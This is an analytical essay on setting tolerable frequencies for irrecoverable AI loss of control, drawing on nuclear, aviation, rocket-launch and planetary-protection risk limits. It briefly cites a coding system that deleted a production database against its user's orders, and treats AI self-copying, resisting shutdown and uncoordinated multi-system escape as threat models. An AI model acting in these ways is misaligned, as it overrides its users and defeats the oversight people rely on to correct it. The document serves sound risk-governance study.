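# Units and tolerable frequencies for irrecoverable AI loss of control

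## What a frequency target has to specify

A frequency target is a limit on how often a given kind of accident may happen. Regulators use such targets where a single accident could do so much harm that nobody wants to find the safe level by trial and error. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

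That target has three parts. The event is a failure that brings the aircraft down, the exposure unit is the flight-hour, and the limit is one in a billion. The limit can't be interpreted without the exposure unit. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at exactly this limit can expect one such failure every twenty years. If the same limit applied per year to the whole fleet, the expected rate would be one failure every billion years.

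A frequency target for advanced AI needs the same three parts. The event would be irrecoverable loss of control, after which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system and have no clear way to regain that ability. Proposed limits range from one in a billion per year to one-off risks of a percent or more. Some of that gap reflects real disagreement about how much danger people should bear, but a good deal of it comes from what each author counts and whether they weigh AI's benefits against the risk.

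### The event

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found no agreed definition of loss of control, so they concentrated on two developed through broad expert consultation. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU AI Act, defines the risk more broadly as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

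Because of the word "reliably", the EU definition covers a great many recoverable events. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct that system, so the episode arguably fits the EU definition, but it does not fit the Safety Report's because regaining control was easy. The *Safety & Security Chapter* does list irreversibility elsewhere, but only among the "contributing" characteristics, which a systemic risk need not have. If we counted events by the EU definition, we would already have exceeded a limit of one in a million per year.

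The wording has since moved. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older "no clear path". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, splits the newer phrase in two. Extremely costly cases call for a plan to contain the system and recover; impossible cases leave nothing to plan for except prevention. Irrecoverable loss of control corresponds roughly to the impossible cases. (Only roughly: people may see no clear path back and find one years later, in which case an event that everyone had counted would drop out of the count.)

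Whether an event is recoverable depends on the world as well as on the AI system. Gruetzemacher argues that physical shutdown switches for power infrastructure, and hardware that refuses unauthorised commands, could make recovery extremely costly where it would otherwise be impossible. The frequency of the irrecoverable event is therefore the frequency at which people lose control multiplied by the probability that recovery then fails. If people lose control once in 1,000 years and recovery fails one time in 100, the irrecoverable event has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. Better emergency planning lowers that frequency without changing any model. Nuclear regulators apply a similar condition when they count "large early releases", which are releases that leave too little time for evacuation.

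The count also depends on severity and on whether gradual cases are included. Gruetzemacher notes that permanent loss of control need not end in extinction and could leave people alive but marginal, so a limit on its frequency is not necessarily a limit on deaths. The Singapore definition includes people passively ceding control, for instance by coming to depend on AI for decisions they once made themselves, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves passive cases out of its discussion of loss of control. A frequency can only count events that have or have not happened by a given date. Slow dependence has no obvious date, so a target that includes it must specify what observable condition marks the point of no return.

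### From a rate to a probability

Frequency, probability and hazard rate are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal for rare events. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, and it can exceed one. For example, an error-prone coding system might delete two databases a year. A probability is the chance of at least one event over a stated amount of exposure, so it is at most one. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next unit of exposure, given that it has not happened yet.

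Suppose the hazard rate is a small number λ in every unit. The chance of getting through one unit safely is then 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through N units is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself N times, which is very close to exp(−λN). The probability of at least one event is whatever remains:

P = 1 − exp(−λN)

With λ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per unit, the formula gives:

| Units of exposure (N) | Probability of at least one event (P) |
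|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |

Up to about this point, P grows almost in proportion to N, so λN is a good enough estimate of it. Beyond this point, λN increasingly overstates P. At 100,000 units λN equals 1, but the probability is 63%, because λN is the average number of events and some histories would contain more than one.

The formula assumes a constant rate. Where the rate changes from one unit to the next, the sum of the separate rates takes the place of λN. It also assumes that safety in one unit tells us nothing about safety in another, and copies of one AI model strain that assumption badly, since they share the same trained parameters and presumably the same flaws. Take 10,000 copies, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing this year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%. If a single hidden flaw makes all of them fail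 or none, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The expected number of failures is 0.1 either way. An insurer who pays out per failure would charge the same average cost for both fleets, but where one failure is enough to lose control for good, the two are nearly ten thousand times apart. (Clustering has its own price, of course: 10,000 copies that fail together are probably much harder to contain than one.)

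### An event that can happen only once

Nuclear engineers can divide the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years, and the average becomes more stable as experience grows. Irrecoverable loss of control of AI worldwide cannot be averaged this way, because the count is zero until the event happens and nobody can start counting again afterwards. A rate of 1 in 100,000 per year is therefore the probability of losing control in the coming year, given that people are still in control when the year begins. It does not mean that people would lose control every 100,000 years, because the world could not recover in between.

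A record with no events is also weak evidence of a very low rate. If the true rate is λ per unit, the chance of no event in N units is exp(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year with 95% confidence would therefore require about 300,000 deployment-years without an event, with systems and operating conditions similar to future ones. AI systems change too fast to accumulate such a record, so estimates have to rely on precursors, such as tests of whether systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that these tests provide evidence about component capabilities, not evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

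Because irrecoverable loss of control can happen only once, the limit must also apply to all AI systems together. An air crash destroys one aircraft while other flights continue, and a passenger's risk on a given flight does not rise when the airline buys more planes. A limit per flight-hour therefore protects each passenger however large the fleet grows. But if any one AI system could cause the whole world to lose control over AI, everyone is exposed to the combined risk of all the systems running, so a limit per system does not protect people unless it accounts for the number of systems.

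Reversing the multiplication converts a limit for the world into a limit for each system. If P is the highest probability that society will tolerate in a year and N is the number of systems in service, each system's annual rate can be at most −ln(1 − P)/N, which is close to P/N when P is small. With a world limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, the limit for each system is 1 in 10 million if there are 10,000 systems and 1 in a billion if there are a million. A fixed limit per system therefore permits a higher total probability as companies add systems.

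Risk accumulates over time in the same way. A constant hazard of 1% per year gives a 63% probability of the event within a century, and over a long enough future any constant hazard makes it almost certain. If the hazard starts at 1% per year and halves every decade, the probability over all future time is about 18%. A yearly limit on a one-time event is therefore incomplete without a maximum number of years or a required rate of decline.

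### Units of exposure and conditions

Six units appear in proposals for AI, or suggest themselves by analogy with other industries.

| Candidate unit | What it counts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| World-year | One year of all AI activity everywhere | Exposure |
| Developer-year | One year of one company's AI activity, including internal use | Exposure |
| Model | One trained model, from training to retirement | Exposure of uneven length |
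| Deployment-year | One AI system in service for one year | Exposure |
| Capability level | Models that have reached a stated level of ability | Condition |
| Unit of compute | An amount of computation, used to train a model or to run it | Condition in training; possible exposure in running |

A true exposure accumulates, so doubling the deployment-years under unchanged conditions doubles the expected number of events. This is why the rate can be multiplied by N. Capability, by contrast, is a level that a system has, and the hazard rate per deployment-year depends on it. A target of "one in a million per capability level" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify how many systems may run at that level or for how long.

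Models fall somewhere in between. Each new model is another chance for something to go wrong, so the risk adds up across models, but one may be in service for three months and another for three years. A probability per model also combines the risks from training, internal testing and all later use. Deployment-years avoid that problem but require a rule for what counts as one system. A company that runs a single model in a million simultaneous sessions for a year could report one deployment-year or a million.

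Computation can play either role. The amount used to train a model is a fixed property of that model. Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", useful mainly because developers can measure it early. The computation used to run models accumulates, and might serve as a rough measure of how much work AI systems are doing.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires a system with the relevant capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. A system with access to cloud computing could acquire new computing resources or copy its own parameters elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity. An average hazard across both kinds of system can therefore mislead. If 9,900 chatbots each had a hazard of one in a billion per year and 100 cloud-connected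 agents each had a hazard of 1 in 100,000, the average would be about 1 in 10 million per deployment-year, but the agents, 1% of the systems, would contribute 99% of the risk. Doubling the number of chatbots would roughly halve the average without reducing the total risk.

Loss of control may also involve many AI systems at once, which a count of single systems does not capture well. Gruetzemacher includes cases in which systems from different owners begin to coordinate or compete for resources faster than people can intervene. Each system might meet its own limit while their interaction exceeds any limit for the world. Of the six units, only the world-year covers such cases without further assumptions, but no particular company is responsible for meeting a limit set per world-year.

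### The limit

British safety regulators divide risk into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the country's nuclear sites, treats a risk as unacceptable when it is so high that only exceptional circumstances could justify it. A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that inspectors will generally not spend resources on reducing it further. Tolerable risks lie between the two, and tolerating a risk means "a willingness to live with a risk in order to secure certain benefits", with confidence that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible.

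Koessler and colleagues give the British nuclear figures for risk to a member of the public. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million per plant-year is broadly acceptable. The tolerable band between these limits spans a factor of a hundred, and ONR says most nuclear activities fall inside it.

A plant at 1 in 100,000 is under the upper figure but still in the middle region, where *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats risks as tolerable only when they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If an extra cooling system would bring the plant down to 1 in 200,000, the operator must install it unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Costs that only match the benefits do not excuse the operator.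 This legal duty applies in all three bands, so it continues even below the lower figure. Inspectors use the two figures to decide where to direct their attention.

These numbers do not transfer directly to AI. Even within Britain, the same limits did not apply to every risk, as HSE observed when the approach spread to other major industrial hazards. The two nuclear figures also describe the danger to one person from one plant. ONR has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 people or more, because a disaster raises concerns that individual risk does not measure.

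If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it would equal the event's hazard rate. A world limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would match the upper British figure for each individual, but with about eight billion people it would mean an expected 800,000 deaths a year. At 1 in a million per year, the level considered broadly acceptable for someone living beside a reactor, there would still be an expected 8,000 deaths a year.

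## Nuclear power: large early releases per reactor-year

The American limits for nuclear power also start from the risk to one person living near a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has converted that risk into two frequencies that engineers can estimate for a particular reactor. Severe damage to the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A large early release, in which much radioactivity escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

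### From a share of everyday risk to two working limits

Nobody could have checked a reactor against such limits in the industry's first two decades. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), no method existed for estimating how often a reactor would fail until a landmark study in 1975. In 1973, regulatory staff had suggested a figure of one serious accident per million reactor-years, but NRC did not act until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania prompted it to. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended that NRC explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for.

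The NRC's commissioners adopted their safety goals in August 1986, after several drafts and a two-year trial. A plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and its risks to society should be no worse than those of competing ways to generate electricity. The commissioners also set two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The commissioners thought people living nearby would have no special reason for concern at that level of risk.

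Both objectives protect individuals, even though the second goal is about society. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, NRC's expert advisory panel, noted in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people an accident affects, so it is the same for a plant near a village as for one near a city. The committee's 1980 draft had included limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. The commissioners adopted neither as a numerical objective.

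By 1981 the advisory committee and an industry group had both proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage. The commissioners put that figure in the trial goals of 1983, dropped it in 1986, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The limit on large early releases followed in 1997, when NRC staff needed a standard for judging proposed changes to plants. Neither limit is a licensing requirement, because the commissioners considered the estimates too uncertain for that. In 2001 they also declined to add the two figures to the policy statement. As of August 2025, NRC had not revised the statement since 1986.

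### Working backwards from a death to a release

The health objectives are awkward to apply directly. Engineers would have to estimate how often each accident occurs, whether the containment building holds, how much radioactivity escapes and how many people it harms, and the estimates become less certain at every stage. NRC staff therefore looked for an earlier event that they could limit instead. The result is a surrogate limit, and its logic is a single division:

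permitted release frequency = tolerable individual risk of early death ÷ chance of early death given a release

NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) gives the inputs. Accidents of all other kinds kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and the tolerable added risk is a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million. Staff took the chance of death given a release from a detailed risk study of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia. In the worst case, where a large hole opens in the containment before people have evacuated, someone within a mile has a 3% chance of dying early. The core damage limit follows from the cancer objective in the same way, pessimistically assuming that the containment is open whenever the core is damaged.

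| Step | Early death and large early release | Fatal cancer and core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable added risk per reactor-year | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
| Chance of death given the accident | 3% | 0.4% |
| Result of the division | 1.67 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Working limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

NRC's study works in the other direction, starting with 1 in 100,000, multiplying by 3%, and confirming that the result is below 5 in 10 million. The division and rounding appear in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors. The difference in direction suggests that the figures came before the justification. People had proposed 1 in 10,000 for core damage more than 25 years before this justification, and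 the division alone would have permitted a frequency five times as high.

White thinks the calculation relies too heavily on one bad case. At Surry, the type of release used to get the 3% figure accounts for only 8% of the early-death risk. Averaging over the seven types that contribute most to that risk, weighted by their expected frequency, gives a chance of death of about 1%. Using this instead of 3% would permit 5 releases per 100,000 reactor-years. So the limit is probably stricter than the health objective requires, at least for plants like Surry. But a regulator who wants one number for many different plants has some reason to base it on a bad case.

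The background risk also changes. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 in 10,000 per year in 2016 to 6.8 in 10,000 in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If NRC updated its sum, the limit would allow more frequent reactor accidents because more people were dying of overdoses. White doubts that overdoses belong in the baseline, but any limit defined as a share of everyday risk has this weakness.

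The same division would give a limit for irrecoverable loss of control of AI, provided that the tolerable individual risk covers all AI systems together. If the event killed everyone, the chance of death given the event would be 100%, and the limit would be 5 in 10 million per year for the whole world. If it killed one person in ten, the limit would be 5 in a million per year. At either limit, the expected toll is about 4,000 deaths a year. For 2,000 people living within a mile of a reactor, the same individual risk amounts to one expected death in a thousand years.

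Surry's 3% came from models of how radioactivity spreads and whom it reaches. For loss of control, the corresponding probability is closer to a guess, and a surrogate limit can be no more reliable than that probability. Suppose the surrogate event is an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, and one such escape in 1,000 leads to irrecoverable loss of control. A world limit of 1 in a million per year on the final event would then permit one escape in 1,000 years. If the true chance were one in ten, the permitted rate would have to be one escape in 100,000 years.

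### Defining a large release

The NRC's first attempt to limit the frequency of large releases failed because nobody could define "large". The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once per million reactor-years, without specifying a size. In 1989 staff suggested counting any release that could cause an early death off site. The commissioners wanted a definition that depended on the plant, not on who lived around it, so staff tried to calculate the amount of radioactivity that would cause at least one early death at a representative site.

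They gave up in 1993. With the frequency fixed at 1 in a million, staff concluded that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to stand for. A small example shows how this can happen. A release just large enough to kill one of 1,000 neighbours gives each of them a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. At one release per million reactor-years, each neighbour's risk is one in a billion per year, which is 500 times below the objective. (Staff at NRC reviewed the history again in a 2013 paper, SECY-13-0029, which also weighs the case for requiring the old measure, possibly alongside the new one.)

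The replacement is large early release frequency (LERF). NRC staff defined a large early release as a significant release that escapes before the effective evacuation of people close to the plant, so that it could cause prompt health effects. An earlier industry guide, from 1995, was more specific. It required a hole in the containment big enough to empty it within an hour, and the hole had to open no later than four hours after the reactor vessel failed.

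A release that ruins a region after everyone has left does not count as a large early release. The NRC has no numerical goal for contaminated land either, although its staff described such contamination as a major societal impact of the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan reopened the question, the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of pursuing a separate policy on property damage. A limit for AI based only on deaths would have a similar gap, since people could survive a permanent loss of control and still have no say in what happens next.

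Canada's regulator defined a large release by quantity, as more than 100 trillion becquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive isotope. At new plants, such a release should happen less than once per million reactor-years, and core damage less than once per 100,000. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommended a core damage frequency of once per 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and once per 100,000 at future ones. It expected emergency measures inside the plant to make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage.

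The factor of ten also appears in the American figures. In 1993 the advisory committee endorsed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 and at most a 10% chance that the containment then fails, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. The committee wanted both numbers so that a plant could not make up for poor containment with excellent protection of the core. For AI, the corresponding numbers would be how often people lose control and how often recovery then fails.

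### Changes to plants and changes to the rules

The limits have their main practical effect when an operator wants to change something, such as how often to test a pump. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide for such requests, sorts them by how much they would raise the estimated frequency of each event per reactor-year:

| NRC's treatment of the request | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in LERF |
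|---|---|---|
| Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Considers it only if the plant's total is below the working limit | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| Does not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million |

NRC treats the boundaries as indicative, and its reviewers look more closely at requests that fall near them. If a plant seems to be well above a working limit, the operator should concentrate on reducing the frequency, but exceeding the limit does not automatically close the plant. The guide also covers tracking cumulative changes, because small increases can add up. A hundred changes, each adding just under 1 in 10 million, would use up nearly the entire release limit.

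During some shutdown work, operators leave the containment open, which makes the release limit impractical. They may then apply a stricter limit to core damage, for example 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Core damage has to be about as rare as the release would otherwise have been, because the last barrier is open. An AI model whose parameters anyone can download is comparable, because its developer can no longer recall it.

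Recent rules give designers of new reactors more choice over which measures of risk they use. In 2019 Congress told NRC to write optional licensing rules for advanced reactors, now known as Part 53. NRC staff wanted these rules to make the 1986 health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. White recounts that the commissioners refused and told staff to let applicants propose their own measures of risk. NRC issued the final rule in March 2026, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists the proposal on health objectives among those that changed.

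Under the final rule, applicants must still demonstrate an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). They could propose core damage frequency and LERF, or other metrics that suit their design better. Part 53 is an optional route for new reactors, so it does not change the guidelines for existing ones. A separate review might change those guidelines. NRC's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026) mentions a comprehensive reform of the agency's regulations under Executive Order 14300.

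### One release in 230 years

The world has about 440 power reactors. If every one of them ran exactly at a given limit, and accidents were independent, the totals would be:

| Limit per reactor-year | Average interval worldwide | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (core damage) | 23 years | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 (large early release) | 230 years | 36% |
| 1 in a million (the abandoned large-release limit) | 2,300 years | 4% |

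The record is roughly in line with the core damage limit in the first row, or somewhat worse. Reactors worldwide have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, and the limit would allow two accidents in that time. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, although American guidelines did not apply to the last two and three events are too few to settle the rate. The release limit is even harder to confirm from experience. As with deployment-years, that would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an event, or nearly 700 years at the present fleet size. Nuclear engineers rely instead on models built from the observable failure rates of pumps, valves and operators.

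Some early proposals based the limit for each reactor on the risk from the whole fleet. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in 1981, according to NRC's history, so that the number of reactors then expected would together have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only once in several decades. Voin Joksimovic and L.F. O'Donnell of the reactor designer General Atomic based their limits on the whole projected life of the American nuclear programme. They considered an accident with a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year 99% certain never to happen, which implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors now accumulate 10,000 reactor-years in 23 years.

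The limit on large early release frequency (LERF) is derived only from the risk to people near one plant, so it would be the same with 40 reactors in the world or 4,000.

People can accept one large early release every 230 years on average because the rest of the world carries on afterwards. The worst health effects fall on people near the plant, other reactors can keep supplying electricity, and engineers can find out what went wrong. The accident at Three Mile Island led to the safety goals. Estimated accident frequencies for new designs are at least ten times lower than for reactors now operating, so the average time between releases should lengthen as new plants replace old ones.

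After an irrecoverable loss of control, people could not apply what they had learned. A 36% chance per century would then be a 36% chance of losing control permanently. If one reactor accident anywhere were equally final, keeping the worldwide frequency below 1 in a million per year would require each of the 440 reactors to stay below about 1 in 440 million per year, which is 4,400 times stricter than the present release limit.

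### Several reactors on one site

NRC has traditionally calculated risk for each reactor separately, even when several share a site and expose the same neighbours. Based on the 3% figure from Surry, a reactor exactly at the release limit adds 3 in 10 million per year to a neighbour's risk of early death. This is below the objective of 5 in 10 million because the limit was rounded down. A second identical reactor brings the total to 6 in 10 million, which exceeds the objective.

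Adding up risk across reactors works if their accidents are independent. Those at Fukushima were not, because one earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors. That is three core damage events when counted per reactor but one when counted per site.

Suppose a site has six reactors, each with a release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and half of each reactor's risk comes from a single large earthquake that would cause releases from all six. Adding the per-reactor figures correctly gives an average of 6 releases per 100,000 years. But the sum doesn't show that the site would have only about 3.5 accidents per 100,000 years, or that one accident in seven would cause releases from all six reactors. A study of one reactor at a time could also be too optimistic about the emergency response, since operators facing six accidents at once would have to share the same crews, pumps and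 access roads.

NRC's 2007 study proposed counting all future reactors on a site together but leaving out existing ones, so a new reactor beside four old ones would still have been treated as if it stood alone. The commissioners had earlier declined to approve a staff recommendation on combined risk, and they asked for outside views on the new proposal. Whether to count reactors together has become a more pressing question with small modular designs, where several units replace one large reactor. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* reports that risk assessments under Part 53 should cover effects across several modules.

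### Testing the reactor-year against AI systems

The reactor-year is a good unit because reactors are easy to count, fairly similar, slow to change and mostly far apart. AI systems meet these conditions much less well.

Every American reactor has a licence, and building another takes years. The number of reactors worldwide is fairly steady, so a limit per reactor also works as a rough limit for the world. By contrast, a developer with enough computers can start thousands of copies of an AI model in a day. If each running copy counts as one system with an independent hazard of 1 in 100,000 per deployment-year, the average time to the first irrecoverable loss of control would be 230 years with 440 copies and about five weeks with a million.

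One plant in Virginia can supply a figure for a whole fleet because the reactors are similar. Even so, NRC staff warned that core damage frequency and LERF might not suit reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, because the releases would differ in size and timing and little detailed risk analysis existed. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that can rent its own computers probably differ more than two reactor designs do. It would help to group AI systems by capability and access and use a separate hazard estimate for each group, but somebody would still have to produce those estimates.

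Reactors also change slowly enough for analysts to assess each change. An operator can estimate the effect of a new testing schedule, and NRC can review the request before the plant adopts it. AI developers often replace a model within months, and they can change an existing model's capabilities in an afternoon by giving it access to new tools. NRC also expects each generation of reactors to be safer than the last, whereas a more capable AI system could be more dangerous unless safeguards improve at least as fast.

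A limit per reactor-year works partly because reactors are far apart. Reactors on separate sites rarely fail from the same cause, and their worst effects reach different people. Copies of one AI model share flaws, so they could fail together, and they could all harm the same people. Better record-keeping cannot change this. A limit per deployment-year would therefore need a cap on the number of systems and an allowance for copies failing together.

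The nuclear figures also leave out deliberate harm. The commissioners excluded sabotage from the safety goals because, they explained in 1983, they had no basis for measuring its risk. An AI system that resists correction would resemble a saboteur more than failed equipment, because its behaviour could depend on the safeguards around it, and failure rates observed under one set of safeguards might not hold under another. For attacks on future plants, NRC's 2007 study proposed assuming that an attack occurs and limiting the resulting risk of death, with only a qualitative scale for how often attacks happen. The counterpart for AI would be a limit on the chance that people fail to regain control once a system has begun to resist them.

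## Aviation, rocket launches and planetary protection: three other units

Reactors run for decades, so it makes sense to count their accidents per year of operation. An aircraft is in danger mostly while flying, a rocket launch takes minutes, and a planet can lose its untouched state only once, so the people who set limits in these fields chose other units. Their figures are hard to compare without knowing what each one covers.

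### One in a billion, for one kind of failure

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the derivation. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated roughly that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking that total would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning faults or combinations of faults that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

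1 in a million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, one condition exactly at the limit would cause one such accident every 20 years on average, and 100 such conditions would cause five a year. At the 1960s rate for all causes, the same fleet would have 50 a year. The FAA warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

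Aircraft designers have to do more than meet the number. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so designers have to provide backups. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For design errors in complex systems, where engineers cannot test every possible state, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on a disciplined development process instead of a probability. The flaws of a trained AI model resemble design errors more than worn parts, so an AI developer who borrowed the one-in-a-billion figure would be applying it to a kind of failure that aviation engineers do not use it for.

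Aviation statisticians count accidents per flight-hour, per flight or per departure. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because time of exposure "relates best to our lives". The choice of unit affects comparisons. At a constant rate per hour, a ten-hour flight is ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight, though each has one take-off and one landing.

### Three hazards, one launch

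The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and it limits the expected number of public casualties per launch. This number is the sum, over all possible accidents, of each accident's probability multiplied by the casualties it would cause. A 1-in-10,000 chance of one casualty therefore counts the same as a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of 100 casualties.

Until 2016 most launches had to meet three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and distant blast damage. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The new figure looks more than three times as loose, but the old limits already allowed 90 in a million in total. The change matters most for a launch whose danger comes mainly from one source. With 80 in a million from debris and almost nothing from the other hazards,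 it would have failed the old rule and passes the new one. (Rounding loosens the limit further. The FAA now states it to one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million also passes.)

If the FAA had recognised a fourth hazard and given it its own limit, equal to each of the others, the permitted total would have risen to 120 in a million without anyone deciding that launches should be more dangerous. A single limit avoids this because the risk from a fourth hazard has to fit within the same total. Separate limits for separate routes to AI loss of control would also permit more risk each time somebody thought of a new route.

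Even the single limit would not cover a vehicle that failed in orbit and later fell to Earth uncontrolled, and neither would the separate limit of 1 in 10,000 for re-entry from orbit. ACTA, a company that builds software for these calculations, raised this objection. The FAA agreed but could do nothing about it, because the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries.

The FAA was following the US Air Force, which had raised its own limit after more than 5,000 launches under the old one. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at a risk of 1 casualty per 10,000 launches, 5,000 launches would cause only half a casualty on average. The FAA made a similar argument when Orbital Sciences, a rocket company, asked it to relax a separate limit of one in a million on the risk to any one member of the public. The agency replied that a record without casualties was to be expected at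 that level, given how few launches there had been.

People on board accept far more risk than bystanders. NASA's threshold for a crewed mission is a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, according to *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. That is about 3,700 times the limit for a bystander, and 100 missions at the threshold would have a 31% chance of killing at least one crew. The actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1%. The limit for launch staff falls in between, with current rules allowing a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed worker, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025).

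The risk limit for bystanders is a better comparison for irrecoverable loss of control of AI than the limit for astronauts. Astronauts know the odds and choose to go, but a loss of control would affect people who never agreed to the risk.

### A shared budget for Mars

If a microbe from Earth began to grow on Mars, scientists might never be able to tell whether the planet had life of its own. In *Planetary Quarantine*, Lawrence Hall of NASA called the chance to study an untouched planet a "once-in-forever opportunity". The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has set limits on such contamination since 1964. COSPAR (2026) offers its current policy as a non-binding standard to help countries comply with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds.

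The 1964 limits applied to each spacecraft. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a lander had to have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of carrying a single living organism. An unsterilised orbiter or flyby craft could have at most a 3-in-100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

Behind these figures was an analysis by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, published in 1965, which started from a total. They wanted a 99.9% chance that scientists could complete 1,200 successful experiments on Mars before contaminating it. That left 1 in 1,000 for contamination, and they gave half to landers and half to orbiters and flybys. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, rearranges their formula so that the total is easy to see. In words:

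chance of contamination = (successful landings × chance of an organism aboard × chance that it gets out × chance that it grows and spreads) + (orbiters and flybys × chance of hitting the planet)

According to the National Academies, COSPAR formally adopted the total of 1 in 1,000 in 1969, though Hall dates it to 1964. The total covered the whole "period of biological exploration", which COSPAR then took to be the 20 years from 1968 to 1988. Each spacefaring nation received a fraction of the total, and NASA divided the American share among its missions. Each of the two Viking launches to Mars got 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the total for the entire world. Hall notes that the method generally favoured orbiters and flybys over landers, because orbiters and flybys could often comply through accurate steering, while landers needed expensive decontamination.

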